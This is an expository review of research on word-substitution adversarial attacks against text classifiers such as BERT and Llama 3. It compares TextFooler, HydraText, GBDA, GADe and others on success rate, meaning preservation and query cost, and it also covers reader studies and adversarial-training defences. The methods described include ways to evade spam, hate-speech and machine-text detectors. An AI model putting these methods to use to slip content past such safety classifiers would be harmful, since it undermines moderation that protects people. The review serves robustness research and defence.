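In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers made 856 judgments about LinkedIn posts. They correctly identified 67.3% of the human-written posts but only 43.0% of those that a language model had altered. They identified 48.9% of the posts altered by the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma 3, a much smaller model. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments on news texts and found that readers could not distinguish the output of six families of language models from human writing.

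With such a model, an attacker may therefore arouse suspicion less often than with word replacements, for which Dyrmishi and colleagues measured a rate of 60.33%. Neither study tested whether the rewritten texts would keep their message.

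## How much success remains under stricter constraints

Readers reject or distrust many of the texts counted as successful attacks. To find out how much the success rate depends on such texts, researchers can tighten an attack's constraints until readers accept most of its output, then measure the rate again. When Morris and colleagues did this for TextFooler in 2020, its success rate against BERT fell from at least 85% to below 15% on all five datasets they tried.

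### Readers' ratings of two attacks

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning and grammar. Morris and colleagues tested that claim for TextFooler and for a 2018 attack that searches with a genetic algorithm. They used TextFooler to attack BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack to attack an LSTM on IMDB. For each combination, ten crowd workers compared each of 100 successful adversarial texts with its original, with the changed characters highlighted. Workers rated how much they agreed that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

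Human ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum for an attack. They also warn that ratings depend on the question asked, because people asked how similar two sentences are tend to give high ratings if most of the words match, even when the meaning differs.

By LanguageTool's count, 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more grammar errors than the originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

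Morris and colleagues also showed readers a mix of original and altered MR sentences and asked which ones a computer had changed. Readers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspected 57.0% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals, which gives a d′ of 1.07. The survey of 378 readers three years later gave almost the same d′.

### Limits chosen with readers

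To set better limits, Morris and colleagues first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated texts at five minimum sentence similarities between 0.95 and 0.99, and workers rated 100 texts at each level. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98. This limit is not directly comparable with limits for the Universal Sentence Encoder because they measured sentence similarity with a BERT-based encoder.

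The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search, applies both minimums and rejects any replacement that adds an error LanguageTool can detect. Each cell in the table gives the figure for TextFooler, then for TFAdjusted.

| Dataset | Meaning kept (1 to 5) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41; 4.06 | 85.0%; 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05; 3.94 | 93.2%; 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37; 4.18 | 86.6%; 10.6% |
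| SNLI | – | 94.5%; 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1%; 14.8% |

On MR, stricter constraints reduced readers' accuracy at spotting altered sentences from 69.2% to 58.8%, so the altered sentences were harder to recognise but still distinguishable from the originals.

Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attacks on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten reviews and TFAdjusted on one. In that review, TFAdjusted changed "clever bits" to "clever traits", while TextFooler changed it to "clever smithereens". In another review, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT then labeled the review negative, which is hard to call a mistake. TFAdjusted failed on that review.

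### Which constraint stops the attack

Morris and colleagues then removed one of TFAdjusted's constraints at a time and measured the success rate again.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
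| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives the unchanged attack's rate on MNLI as 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

The minimum word similarity accounts for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the minimum sentence similarity of 0.98 still applied. This is unsurprising for long reviews, where a single bad replacement barely lowers the sentence score.

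The grammar check made almost no difference. It misses most wrong verb forms, and Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often produces these errors.

### Why TextFooler seemed better than the genetic attack

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the genetic attack's paper reported for the genetic attack. But TextFooler accepted word similarities as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues compared the two search methods under equal constraints by attacking BERT on 1,000 MR sentences. The cells show the success rate and the average number of queries.

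| Search | TextFooler's constraints | TFAdjusted's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1%; 77 | 10.6%; 27 |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0%; 3,226 | 12.0%; 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better in both cases, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. The genetic search's advantage is smaller than the difference between the paper's two figures for TextFooler on MR, 86.6% and 91.1%. Changing the constraints, however, moved the success rate by about 80 points.

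The comparison also suggests that TFAdjusted's success rate is low because few texts that meet the strict constraints fool BERT, rather than because its greedy search misses many that do. Under these constraints, the genetic search used over 160 times as many queries as the greedy search but raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

### Varying the pool and each constraint

TFAdjusted changes only a few settings of one attack. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a broader range of settings in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*. They kept the search fixed and varied the pool, the number of candidates and each constraint. They attacked BERT on AG News, MR and SST-2, with 500 texts and two runs for each setting.

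On AG News, increasing the number of candidates per step from 10 to 50 raised the success rate by 19%. The attack also changed 15% fewer words, and its grammar, perplexity and similarity scores improved slightly, but it needed 121% more queries.

WordNet and HowNet needed the fewest queries but succeeded less often than word vectors or masked language models. Requesting more candidates from WordNet and HowNet made little difference, probably because they contain few. WordNet and word vectors raised perplexity the most. RoBERTa added the fewest grammar errors, and some of its altered texts had fewer errors than the originals.

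All four kinds of constraint tended to lower the success rate, but they did not all make the texts better:

| Constraint | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity | Most measures | Grammar in some tests |
| Minimum word similarity | Varied between tests | Grammar in all tests |
| Same part of speech | Perplexity | Grammar; often the number of changes and similarity |
| No changes to function words | Perplexity, grammar and number of changes in most tests | Very little |

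The word-similarity rule probably adds grammar errors because, as Chiang and Lee found, a high minimum similarity favours other forms of the original word over true synonyms. The part-of-speech rule may do harm because it leaves fewer candidates, so the attack has to change more words.

### Eight attacks in a strict and a loose setting

Zhan and colleagues used these results to design two standard settings, each with 20 candidates per word. The Search Space for ImPerceptibility (SSIP) takes candidates from HowNet, requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and does not allow changes to function words. The Search Space for EffecTiveness (SSET) takes candidates from RoBERTa and has no constraints on meaning or grammar. They then ran eight attacks against BERT in both settings and in each attack's own setting, without changing the attacks' search methods. Each cell gives the success rate on AG News,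 then on MR.

| Attack | SSIP | Own setting | SSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 9.7%; 29.8% | 17.9%; 61.3% | 81.6%; 96.6% |
| Genetic attack (GA) | 14.8%; 32.6% | 26.0%; 52.4% | 37.2%; 74.9% |
| Faster-GA | 20.9%; 51.9% | 16.5%; 43.1% | 41.8%; 92.6% |
| Improved-GA | 21.1%; 49.9% | 33.0%; 78.3% | 50.2%; 95.9% |
| TextBugger | 10.8%; 27.6% | 54.4%; 58.7% | 87.3%; 98.4% |
| TextFooler | 8.3%; 28.7% | 50.6%; 71.8% | 85.2%; 96.4% |
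| Zang and colleagues | 25.6%; 47.5% | 56.8%; 90.1% | 94.0%; 100% |
| PWWS | 20.8%; 42.1% | 46.5%; 80.2% | 82.1%; 98.8% |

Averaged over all 16 tests, success was 52.3% in the attacks' own settings, 27.6% in SSIP and 82.0% in SSET. On the whole, then, stricter constraints meant less success. But the other measures do not always follow the same order, as TextFooler's results on AG News show:

| TextFooler on AG News | SSIP | Own setting | SSET |
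|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.33% | 50.63% | 85.15% |
| Increase in perplexity | 51.6% | 444.5% | 218.8% |
| Grammar errors added per text | 0.167 | 1.195 | −0.043 |
| Words changed | 6.1% | 23.5% | 27.8% |
| Sentence similarity | 0.914 | 0.872 | 0.809 |

(Zhan and colleagues label the changed words as a number, but the figures only make sense as percentages. An average of 20.6 changed words per text, their result for TextFooler in SSET on MR, would be more than the length of a typical MR sentence.)

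TextFooler succeeded more often under SSET than in its own setting, and it raised perplexity less than half as much. The texts it altered under SSET had slightly fewer grammar errors than the originals. On both datasets, all eight attacks added fewer grammar errors under SSET than in their own settings, and six of them raised perplexity less.

RoBERTa probably explains this, because it suggests words that fit the sentence. But it can also suggest "bad" in place of "good", and SSET has no rule against that, so some of the extra successes may be texts whose correct label changed. Similarity fell, and no readers checked the texts, so the gain in fluency does not show that the attacks became harder to notice.

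Faster-GA, a quicker version of the genetic attack, is a better counterexample to a simple trade-off. It succeeded more often in SSIP than in its own setting on both datasets. On AG News it also changed 7.9% of words instead of 12.1%, and did better on perplexity, grammar and similarity. Its own setting offers only eight word-vector candidates per word, so SSIP gave it both more options and a stricter check on meaning. It needed about 25,300 queries per success in SSIP, up from about 3,400.

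These rates are more useful for comparing settings than for estimating how vulnerable BERT is. TextFooler succeeded on only 50.6% of AG News texts in its own setting, whereas Jin and colleagues' figures give 86.7%. Zhan and colleagues also halved the number of search rounds for four attacks and cut the number of altered texts kept in each round from 60 to 10, which may have lowered their success. SSIP checks meaning with BERTScore, which Morris had found nearly useless as a constraint. Results also depend on which strict constraints are used. TextFooler's search succeeded on 28.7% of MR texts in SSIP but only 10.6% under TFAdjusted's constraints.

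### Whether BERT is robust to true synonyms

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue that most reported successes come from feeding BERT bad text. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on AG News and on Yelp reviews under 80 words. Crowd workers then saw short passages with one replaced word highlighted and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of replacements by TextFooler, 13% by PWWS, 7% by BERT-Attack and 3% by BAE.

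An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues count it as faithful only if every one of them is acceptable. If a share q of replacements is acceptable and p(i) is the share of texts with i replacements, they estimate the share of faithful texts as

Σ p(i) · qⁱ

If each replacement has a 24% chance of being faithful (q = 0.24), a text with two replacements has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Across all successful texts, this gives an estimated faithful share of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's main claim, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning, follows from these estimates.

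That estimate assumes that good and bad replacements are spread independently over the texts. If the good ones cluster in certain texts, more texts could be faithful. In the extreme case, where every text has the same number of replacements and the good ones are all concentrated in the same texts, the share for TextFooler would be 24%. Hauser and colleagues think the true share is more likely to be lower than their estimate, because readers may reject several changes together even if they would accept each one alone.

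The criterion is also much stricter than requiring readers to assign the correct label. Readers in the 378-person survey labeled TextFooler's texts correctly 85.9% of the time. Many of these texts therefore contain a replacement that readers would reject, but the classifier still makes a real mistake about their sentiment.

Hauser and colleagues also found a fault in how TextFooler checks sentence similarity. It compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small losses can add up. They convert the published setting to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.878, although other papers give 0.5. A minimum of 0.878 allows an angle of up to 28.6 degrees between the vectors of successive versions. Two steps of that size in the same direction would reduce the similarity to the original to 0.54, and three would reduce it to 0.07.

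They fixed this fault and then raised the limits step by step. The sentence scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
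| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Most of the drop in success on AG News came from comparing each version with the original, before Hauser and colleagues raised any threshold. Other attacks were just as sensitive to mild constraints. A minimum word similarity of 0.5 lowered PWWS's success on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4% and BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7%.

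*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports lower attack success under a stricter similarity limit. TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier on 66.7% of texts, while A2T, which requires a word similarity of at least 0.8, fooled it on 25.4%. A2T also considers fewer candidates than TextFooler, so the similarity limit may explain only part of the gap.

High similarity thresholds also discard good replacements, which is the main objection to inferring robustness from such figures. Hauser and colleagues themselves raise this objection against TFAdjusted. Morris and colleagues set their thresholds where the average rating reached "agree", but workers had accepted many individual replacements that fell below them. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 replacements with a similarity above 0.9 are good, and 30% of 5,000 replacements between 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.9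 would then keep 800 good replacements and discard 1,500 good ones.

In one of the ten printed attacks, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which switched BERT's label from negative to positive. The new wording is slightly unusual, but many readers would accept it. TFAdjusted found no adversarial version of this review.

Strict limits can also let through changes that are not synonyms. Morris and colleagues' lead example of a TFAdjusted success changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which only makes the noun plural. A success rate under these limits therefore leaves out some good synonyms and includes some substitutions that are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee leave open whether attacks with real synonyms would work.

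The evidence strongly supports the claim that BERT is much more robust than attack success rates of 80% or 90% suggest, but not the claim that it is robust without qualification. With minimums of 0.7 and 0.90, which Hauser and colleagues do not consider particularly strong, TextFooler still succeeded on a quarter of the Yelp reviews. A spammer with many messages to choose from could manage with an even lower rate.

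### Training on strict or loose examples

Researchers often add adversarial texts to a classifier's training data to make it more robust. Strict constraints yield cleaner texts but far fewer. Morris and colleagues generated 7,382 adversarial texts from 9,595 MR training sentences with TextFooler, and 825 with TFAdjusted. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times on each version, with different random starting points.

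Training on TextFooler's texts lowered accuracy on normal test sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain in robustness, but Morris and colleagues found that results varied considerably between training runs and suspect that the earlier gain was due to chance. Their test doesn't separate the effect of the texts' quality from the effect of their number, because the TFAdjusted set was also one-ninth the size. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler texts, to match the smaller set, would have settled this.

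Hauser and colleagues got clearer gains from loosely constrained examples. They compared three methods, one of which needs no attack. For each training text, that method selects up to 40% of the words, favouring those that matter most to the classifier, and replaces each with a random word whose similarity to the original is above 0.5. The table shows how often TextFooler, with its original settings, then fooled BERT.

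| Training method | AG News | Yelp | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.0% | 90.5% | 0.3; 0.5 |
| Attack once, add the texts | 56.2% | 95.1% | 45; 57 |
| Attack throughout training | 34.5% | 59.5% | 160; 108 |
| Random replacements | 52.4% | 29.8% | 5.6; 9.1 |

Random replacements also helped against stricter attacks. With minimums of 0.8 and 0.90, TextFooler's success fell from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on normal texts barely changed. Training texts can therefore be useful even if many would fail a reader's test. The Yelp comparison is somewhat unfair to the slowest method because Hauser and colleagues had to stop it early.

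They also added a second defence, which classifies eight randomly altered copies of each text and adds up the logits. Together, the two defences reduced TextFooler's success to below 5%. But the attack had not targeted the second defence, so an attacker who could query the complete system might do better.

### Classifiers built on large language models

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tested word replacement under moderate constraints on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models received instructions for each task but no further training. The attacker could see only the models' written answers, so it asked for several guesses and a confidence rating for each, from "lowest" to "highest". It converted these answers into a rough probability and kept any replacement that lowered that probability.

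The attack could change at most five words per text, took candidates from counter-fitted word vectors and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps. Each cell gives the model's accuracy before the attack, then the attack's success rate.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.6%; 19.7% | 61.6%; 30.7% | 60.2%; 45.7% |
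| Mistral 7B | 87.9%; 17.9% | 66.0%; 38.3% | 59.9%; 39.3% |

The attack succeeded most often where the models were least accurate. Guessing would give 50% on StrategyQA, so the models probably only slightly favored many of their correct answers there, and a small change could reverse them. SST-2 is a fairer test of robustness, and fewer than one attack in five succeeded on it. Even those successes include some very odd texts. In one review, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", which readers would surely notice.

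Without a minimum similarity, success rates are much higher. Belde and colleagues' WordNet attacks fooled a Llama 3 classifier on nearly all IMDB reviews and succeeded on 66% to 69% of AG News texts. On AG News, the attacks changed 28% to 31% of the words, and the average similarity to the originals was only 0.72. Belde and colleagues did not have people check the texts. The attacks also had access to the classifier's probabilities, so the missing constraint is only one reason for the higher rates.

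An attack can have low success even when its constraints are not strict. *From Insight to Exploit* tested an older method, PromptAttack, on GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. PromptAttack has a language model make small edits such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Even without its usual limits on changed words and similarity, it fooled either model on at most 1.2% of texts in tests with spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. It makes its edits without feedback from the target, which may explain much of its failure. Formento and colleagues tried a word-replacement attack without such feedback on the smaller Llama 3, and it succeeded on only 2.2% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 19.7% for their own guided attack.

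An attack's success can depend as much on the task as on the search method. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a greedy attack on a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text, with replacements proposed by BERT. On 49 of 50 texts, no replacement lowered the detector's score enough to be worth making. The classification of a film review may depend on a few words like "superb", but the signs of machine writing seem to be spread across the whole text.

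*From Insight to Exploit* had far more success when language models analysed why the target chose its label and used that analysis to rewrite the text. This fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset, and the larger Llama 3 on 61% to 100%. A limit on changed words would rule out many such rewrites, so the attack instead uses a language model to judge whether the new text is similar enough to the original. In a simpler version of the attack, many rewrites contained only fragments of the original message, but Llama 3, the judge, still gave them high similarity scores.

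## Attacks that pursue both aims at once

The attacks compared so far search for edits that make the classifier predict a wrong label, and rely on constraints to keep those edits imperceptible. Tightening the constraints makes the edits harder to notice but lowers the success rate. TFAdjusted, for example, preserves meaning better than TextFooler but succeeds far less often.

TextFooler and TFAdjusted lie on a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one aim without losing on another. A stricter limit on changes in meaning only picks another point on the front. An attack that succeeded as often as TextFooler and kept the meaning as well as TFAdjusted would move the front, because there would be no reason to use either older attack.

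Some attacks try to achieve both aims by making imperceptibility part of the search. They penalise unnatural texts, minimise the size of the change as a separate objective, or fool the classifier first and then make the text more like the original.

### A penalty in the objective

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) describes GBDA, a white-box attack. For each position in the text, GBDA stores a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The classifier receives a blend of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Unlike words, the probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradients show which way to adjust them.

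At first, nearly all the probability is on the original tokens. GBDA then takes 100 steps to minimise

L = fooling loss + λ₁ · (−ln P(text)) + λ₂ · (1 − BERTScore)

GBDA's loss has three terms. The first, the fooling loss, is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, plus a safety margin, and it cannot go below zero. The second uses a language model to penalise unlikely text, and the third penalises loss of meaning. Once the classifier is wrong by the safety margin, only the second and third terms can still improve. Finally, GBDA draws complete texts from the probabilities until one fools the classifier.

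The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine which point on the front the attack targets. Suppose one version fools the classifier and has a BERTScore of 0.80, while another scores 0.95 but leaves the correct class ahead by one logit. Ignoring fluency and the safety margin, λ₂ = 5 gives them losses of 1.0 and 1.25, so the successful version has the lower loss. With λ₂ = 10, the losses are 2.0 and 1.5, so the unsuccessful version has the lower loss. On AG News, a higher λ₂ made the changes milder, but the attack needed more queries to reach the same success.

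GBDA, with full access to BERT, lowered the model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp. To compare GBDA with black-box attacks, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues adjusted GBDA's probabilities using another model, GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on BERT, using only the labels BERT returned. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy under attack, similarity to the original text, measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, and the number of queries.

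| Attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 8.8%; 0.69; 107 | 2.6%; 0.83; 43 | 8.5%; 0.92; 116 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6%; 0.63; 213 | 5.1%; 0.77; 273 | 11.4%; 0.86; 454 |
| TextFooler | 12.6%; 0.57; 357 | 6.6%; 0.74; 743 | 13.6%; 0.86; 1,134 |
| BAE | 13.0%; 0.75; 419 | 12.0%; 0.90; 434 | 24.0%; 0.95; 592 |

GBDA did better than BERT-Attack and TextFooler on all three measures, so by these measures it improved the trade-off between attack success and similarity. BAE fooled BERT less often than GBDA but kept a higher similarity, so neither was better on both. GBDA optimised BERTScore, but the similarity scores came from a different model, which avoids the common bias of evaluating an attack with the metric it optimised. The query counts exclude the computation on GPT-2, which the attacker runs privately.

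Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues did not test the texts on readers, and some of their examples change the meaning. In a news item about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, GBDA changed "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona". Without the fluency penalty, it produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission", so the penalty helps produce real words but doesn't keep the facts the same. In an MNLI example about pesticide limits, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value". The classifier changed its answer from contradiction to entailment, and the new answer is arguably right for the changed text.

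*TextGrad* (2022) notes that GBDA doesn't limit the number of changed words. Its own attack changes at most 25% of the words. The attack draws 20 texts and returns the successful one with the lowest perplexity, much as BU-SPOF returns the most similar one. Choosing among successes doesn't reduce the success rate, so this step improves fluency and its only drawback is the extra computation.

### HydraText and its three objectives

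Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, avoid weights altogether. Their attack, HydraText, scores every version of a text on three objectives:

1. **Fooling the classifier.** The score is 1 if the label is wrong, and otherwise 1 minus the probability of the original label.
2. **Few changes.** The fewer words the version changes, the better.
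3. **Similarity.** The Universal Sentence Encoder compares the version with the original.

Every successful text scores exactly 1 on the first objective, so making the classifier more confident in its error does not improve that score.

One text dominates another if it is at least as good on the first two objectives and better on at least one. If they tie on both, the text more similar to the original dominates. Similarity serves only as a tiebreaker because it usually falls as the number of changes rises.

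HydraText keeps a set of texts, which at first contains only the original. In each round, it picks a text from the set at random and makes up to three new versions:

- **Insertion** replaces a word that is still original.
- **Deletion** restores the original word in one position.
- **Exchange** swaps one replacement for another candidate.

A new version joins the set unless a text already in the set dominates it. It then replaces every text in the set that is no better on either of the first two objectives. The search stops after 2,000 rounds, or earlier if it has tried every one-word variation on its best text.

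For example, the invented review "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb" has a fooling score of 0.10 before any changes. The table shows five new versions, again with invented probabilities.

| Step | Replacements in the new version | Made by | Fooling score | Words changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb → terrific | Insertion | 0.29 | 1 | Joins the set |
| 2 | superb → magnificent | Exchange | 0.16 | 1 | Rejected, since step 1 dominates it |
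| 3 | superb → terrific, acting → playing | Insertion | 1 | 2 | Joins as the first success |
| 4 | superb → terrific, acting → performing | Exchange | 1 | 2 | More similar, so it replaces step 3 |
| 5 | drags → crawls | Insertion | 1 | 1 | Joins and pushes out steps 1 and 4 |

The set now contains the original and "The plot crawls, yet the acting is superb", which reads well and changes only one word. TextFooler would have stopped at the version with two changed words, without trying to replace "drags", which it ranked last. HydraText found the better text because it kept searching after its first success and could still start from the original.

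HydraText's set can never contain two successful texts. They would tie on the first objective, so the one with fewer changes would dominate. If they had the same number of changes, the one more similar to the original would dominate, and if they were also equally similar, the newer text would replace the older. HydraText therefore returns its one successful text without weighing the objectives against each other at the end.

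The unsuccessful texts in the set are still useful. Each has fewer changes than the current success, which would otherwise have eliminated it, so replacing one more word gives a version with at most as many changes as the success. If that version fools the classifier, it either has fewer changes or has the same number and is compared with the current success on similarity.

### What HydraText gained and what it cost

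Liu, Lu and colleagues compared HydraText with four other attacks that use the classifier's probabilities. They attacked texts of 10 to 100 words, allowed about 6,000 queries per text, and counted any text with more than 25% of its words changed as a failure. The table shows each attack's success rate, similarity and number of queries against BERT.

| Attack | MR | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
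| PWWS | 44.47%; 0.609; 36 | 62.38%; 0.726; 123 | 46.96%; 0.494; 72 |
| Genetic attack | 57.29%; 0.575; 795 | 77.72%; 0.719; 3,032 | 34.78%; 0.585; 4,326 |
| TextFooler | 78.59%; 0.597; 128 | 99.25%; 0.787; 221 | 57.54%; 0.647; 338 |
| Zang and colleagues | 84.59%; 0.615; 502 | 99.91%; 0.771; 2,912 | 66.38%; 0.605; 5,126 |
| HydraText | 86.12%; 0.702; 272 | 100%; 0.851; 1,324 | 75.04%; 0.676; 1,357 |

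The comparison with Zang and colleagues' attack is the most informative because both attacks take their candidate words from HowNet. HydraText did better on every measure in the table, so its search improved the trade-off between attack success and imperceptibility without using a different set of candidates.

HydraText also had a higher success rate and similarity than the greedy attacks, but it used 2 to 6 times as many queries as TextFooler and 7 to 19 times as many as PWWS. If an attacker also wants to save queries, the greedy attacks remain on the Pareto front. Even among greedy attacks, saving queries can mean changing more words. Belde and colleagues cut the queries per success against DistilBERT on IMDB from 425 to 362 by finding the most important sentence first, but the share of changed words rose from 7% to 9%.

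HydraText had the highest similarity in all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and the highest success rate in nine, including one tie. Its lead in similarity is partly due to the use of the same encoder to guide the search and to measure the results. Perplexity is a more independent check because HydraText does not optimise it. HydraText had the lowest perplexity in 12 of the 15 combinations. On AG News against BERT, its texts had a perplexity of 219, while those of the other four attacks had 355 or more.

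### Success multiplied by validity

Liu, Lu and colleagues also asked five volunteers to label altered MR sentences that had fooled BERT. By majority vote, 77.78% of HydraText's texts kept their original label, compared with 66.67% for Zang and colleagues' attack and 62.96% for GADe, a label-only attack. The volunteers also rated how human the texts seemed, from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (written by a person). HydraText averaged 3.59, Zang and colleagues' attack 3.18, and GADe 2.96.

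A success rate includes texts whose correct label has changed, while a validity rate ignores texts on which the attack failed. Multiplying the two estimates the share of all attacked texts that become valid successes:

- HydraText: 86.12% × 77.78% ≈ 67%
- Zang and colleagues: 84.59% × 66.67% ≈ 56%

These products are rough estimates and do not come from the paper. They are based on the assumptions that the judged texts were typical of all successes, that HydraText's judged texts came from the version that uses probabilities, and that other readers would agree with the volunteers. The calculation also attributes every wrong label to the attack, although readers mislabel some unaltered texts too.

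The size of the test matters more. The paper mentions 400 texts, but no whole number of texts out of 400 gives 77.78%. All three percentages fit a test of 27 texts per attack, of which 21, 18 and 17 were valid, or a multiple of those numbers. If there were only 27, HydraText's lead over Zang and colleagues' attack is three texts. Given the margins of error, HydraText's product could then be anywhere from about 53% to 81% and the other attack's from about 41% to 71%, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

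The printed examples favour HydraText. In "a solid performance by Arliss Howard", it changed "solid" to "dependable", while Zang and colleagues' attack produced "a much performance" and GADe produced "a sturdy discharging". For "a terrific date movie", the three versions were, in the same order, "a glamorous date movie", "a heavy date movie" and "a sumptuous yesterday movie". "Glamorous" is still praise, but it means something different from "terrific", and a test of sentiment labels would not detect that change.

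### Working back from a first success

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) introduced GADe, which first replaces words at random until the classifier gives the wrong label. It then restores original words to get close to the point where the label would flip back, and uses a genetic search to find versions that are more similar to the original text but still fool the classifier.

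The random starting text is far from the original. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on MR with a CNN, the starting text differed from the original in 39% of its words and had a similarity of only 0.18. By the end of the paper's own attack, 11% of the words were changed and the similarity was 0.75. On IMDB with the same type of classifier, the share of changed words fell from 31% to 3% and the similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.93.

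The random start also determines the success rate, because the later steps keep only changes that leave the text misclassified. Attacks that use the same start therefore succeed on the same texts, and researchers can compare them on imperceptibility alone. Any gain in imperceptibility improves the best available trade-off at that success rate.

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the genetic search with gradual shifts in a word-vector space. Its objective has three terms. One rewards similarity between the whole texts, one keeps each replacement close to its original word, and one limits the number of changed words.

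HQA-Attack returns to working with individual words:

1. For each changed word, it calculates how similar the text would be to the original with that word restored. This needs no queries to the target classifier.
2. It tries the restorations in order, starting with the most similar result, and keeps the first that leaves the label wrong. It then recalculates all the similarities and repeats the step until no restoration works.
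3. For each word that is still changed, it tries five random synonyms and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity without losing the wrong label.
4. It compares that word with five of its own synonyms to estimate which direction in the vector space increases similarity, and picks a replacement in that direction.

With up to 1,000 queries against BERT, HQA-Attack reached an average similarity of 0.742 on MR, compared with 0.673 for TextHoaxer and 0.625 for GADe. On AG News, the figures were 0.738, 0.632 and 0.605. HQA-Attack also had the highest similarity in a small test on Google Cloud's text classifier, with 0.818 compared with 0.761 for TextHoaxer, although both changed about 7% of the words.

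Restoring words one at a time can leave an attack stuck with more changes than necessary. Suppose the random start turns the invented review into "The story crawls, yet the playing is terrific". The attack restores "plot", then "drags", and the label stays negative. Restoring either "acting" or "superb" would now make the label positive again, so two changes remain. Had the attack restored "acting" and "superb" instead of "drags", it would have reached the version whose only change is "crawls". HQA-Attack sometimes returns to an earlier version when it stops making progress, which may help, but each attempt uses queries.

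### LBA and small query budgets

Guo, Zhong and colleagues designed LBA to avoid such dead ends with few queries. LBA uses the same random start and then restores some of the original words. In each later step, it picks one of the positions that the start had changed, even if it has since restored the original word there, and tries a random synonym. Before querying the target, it gives the new version a score

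π = A · Q

A depends on how often the word in that position had changed in texts that fooled the classifier. Q measures quality, with a weight of 0.50 on the reduction in changed words, 0.25 on similarity, 0.15 on grammar and 0.10 on perplexity.

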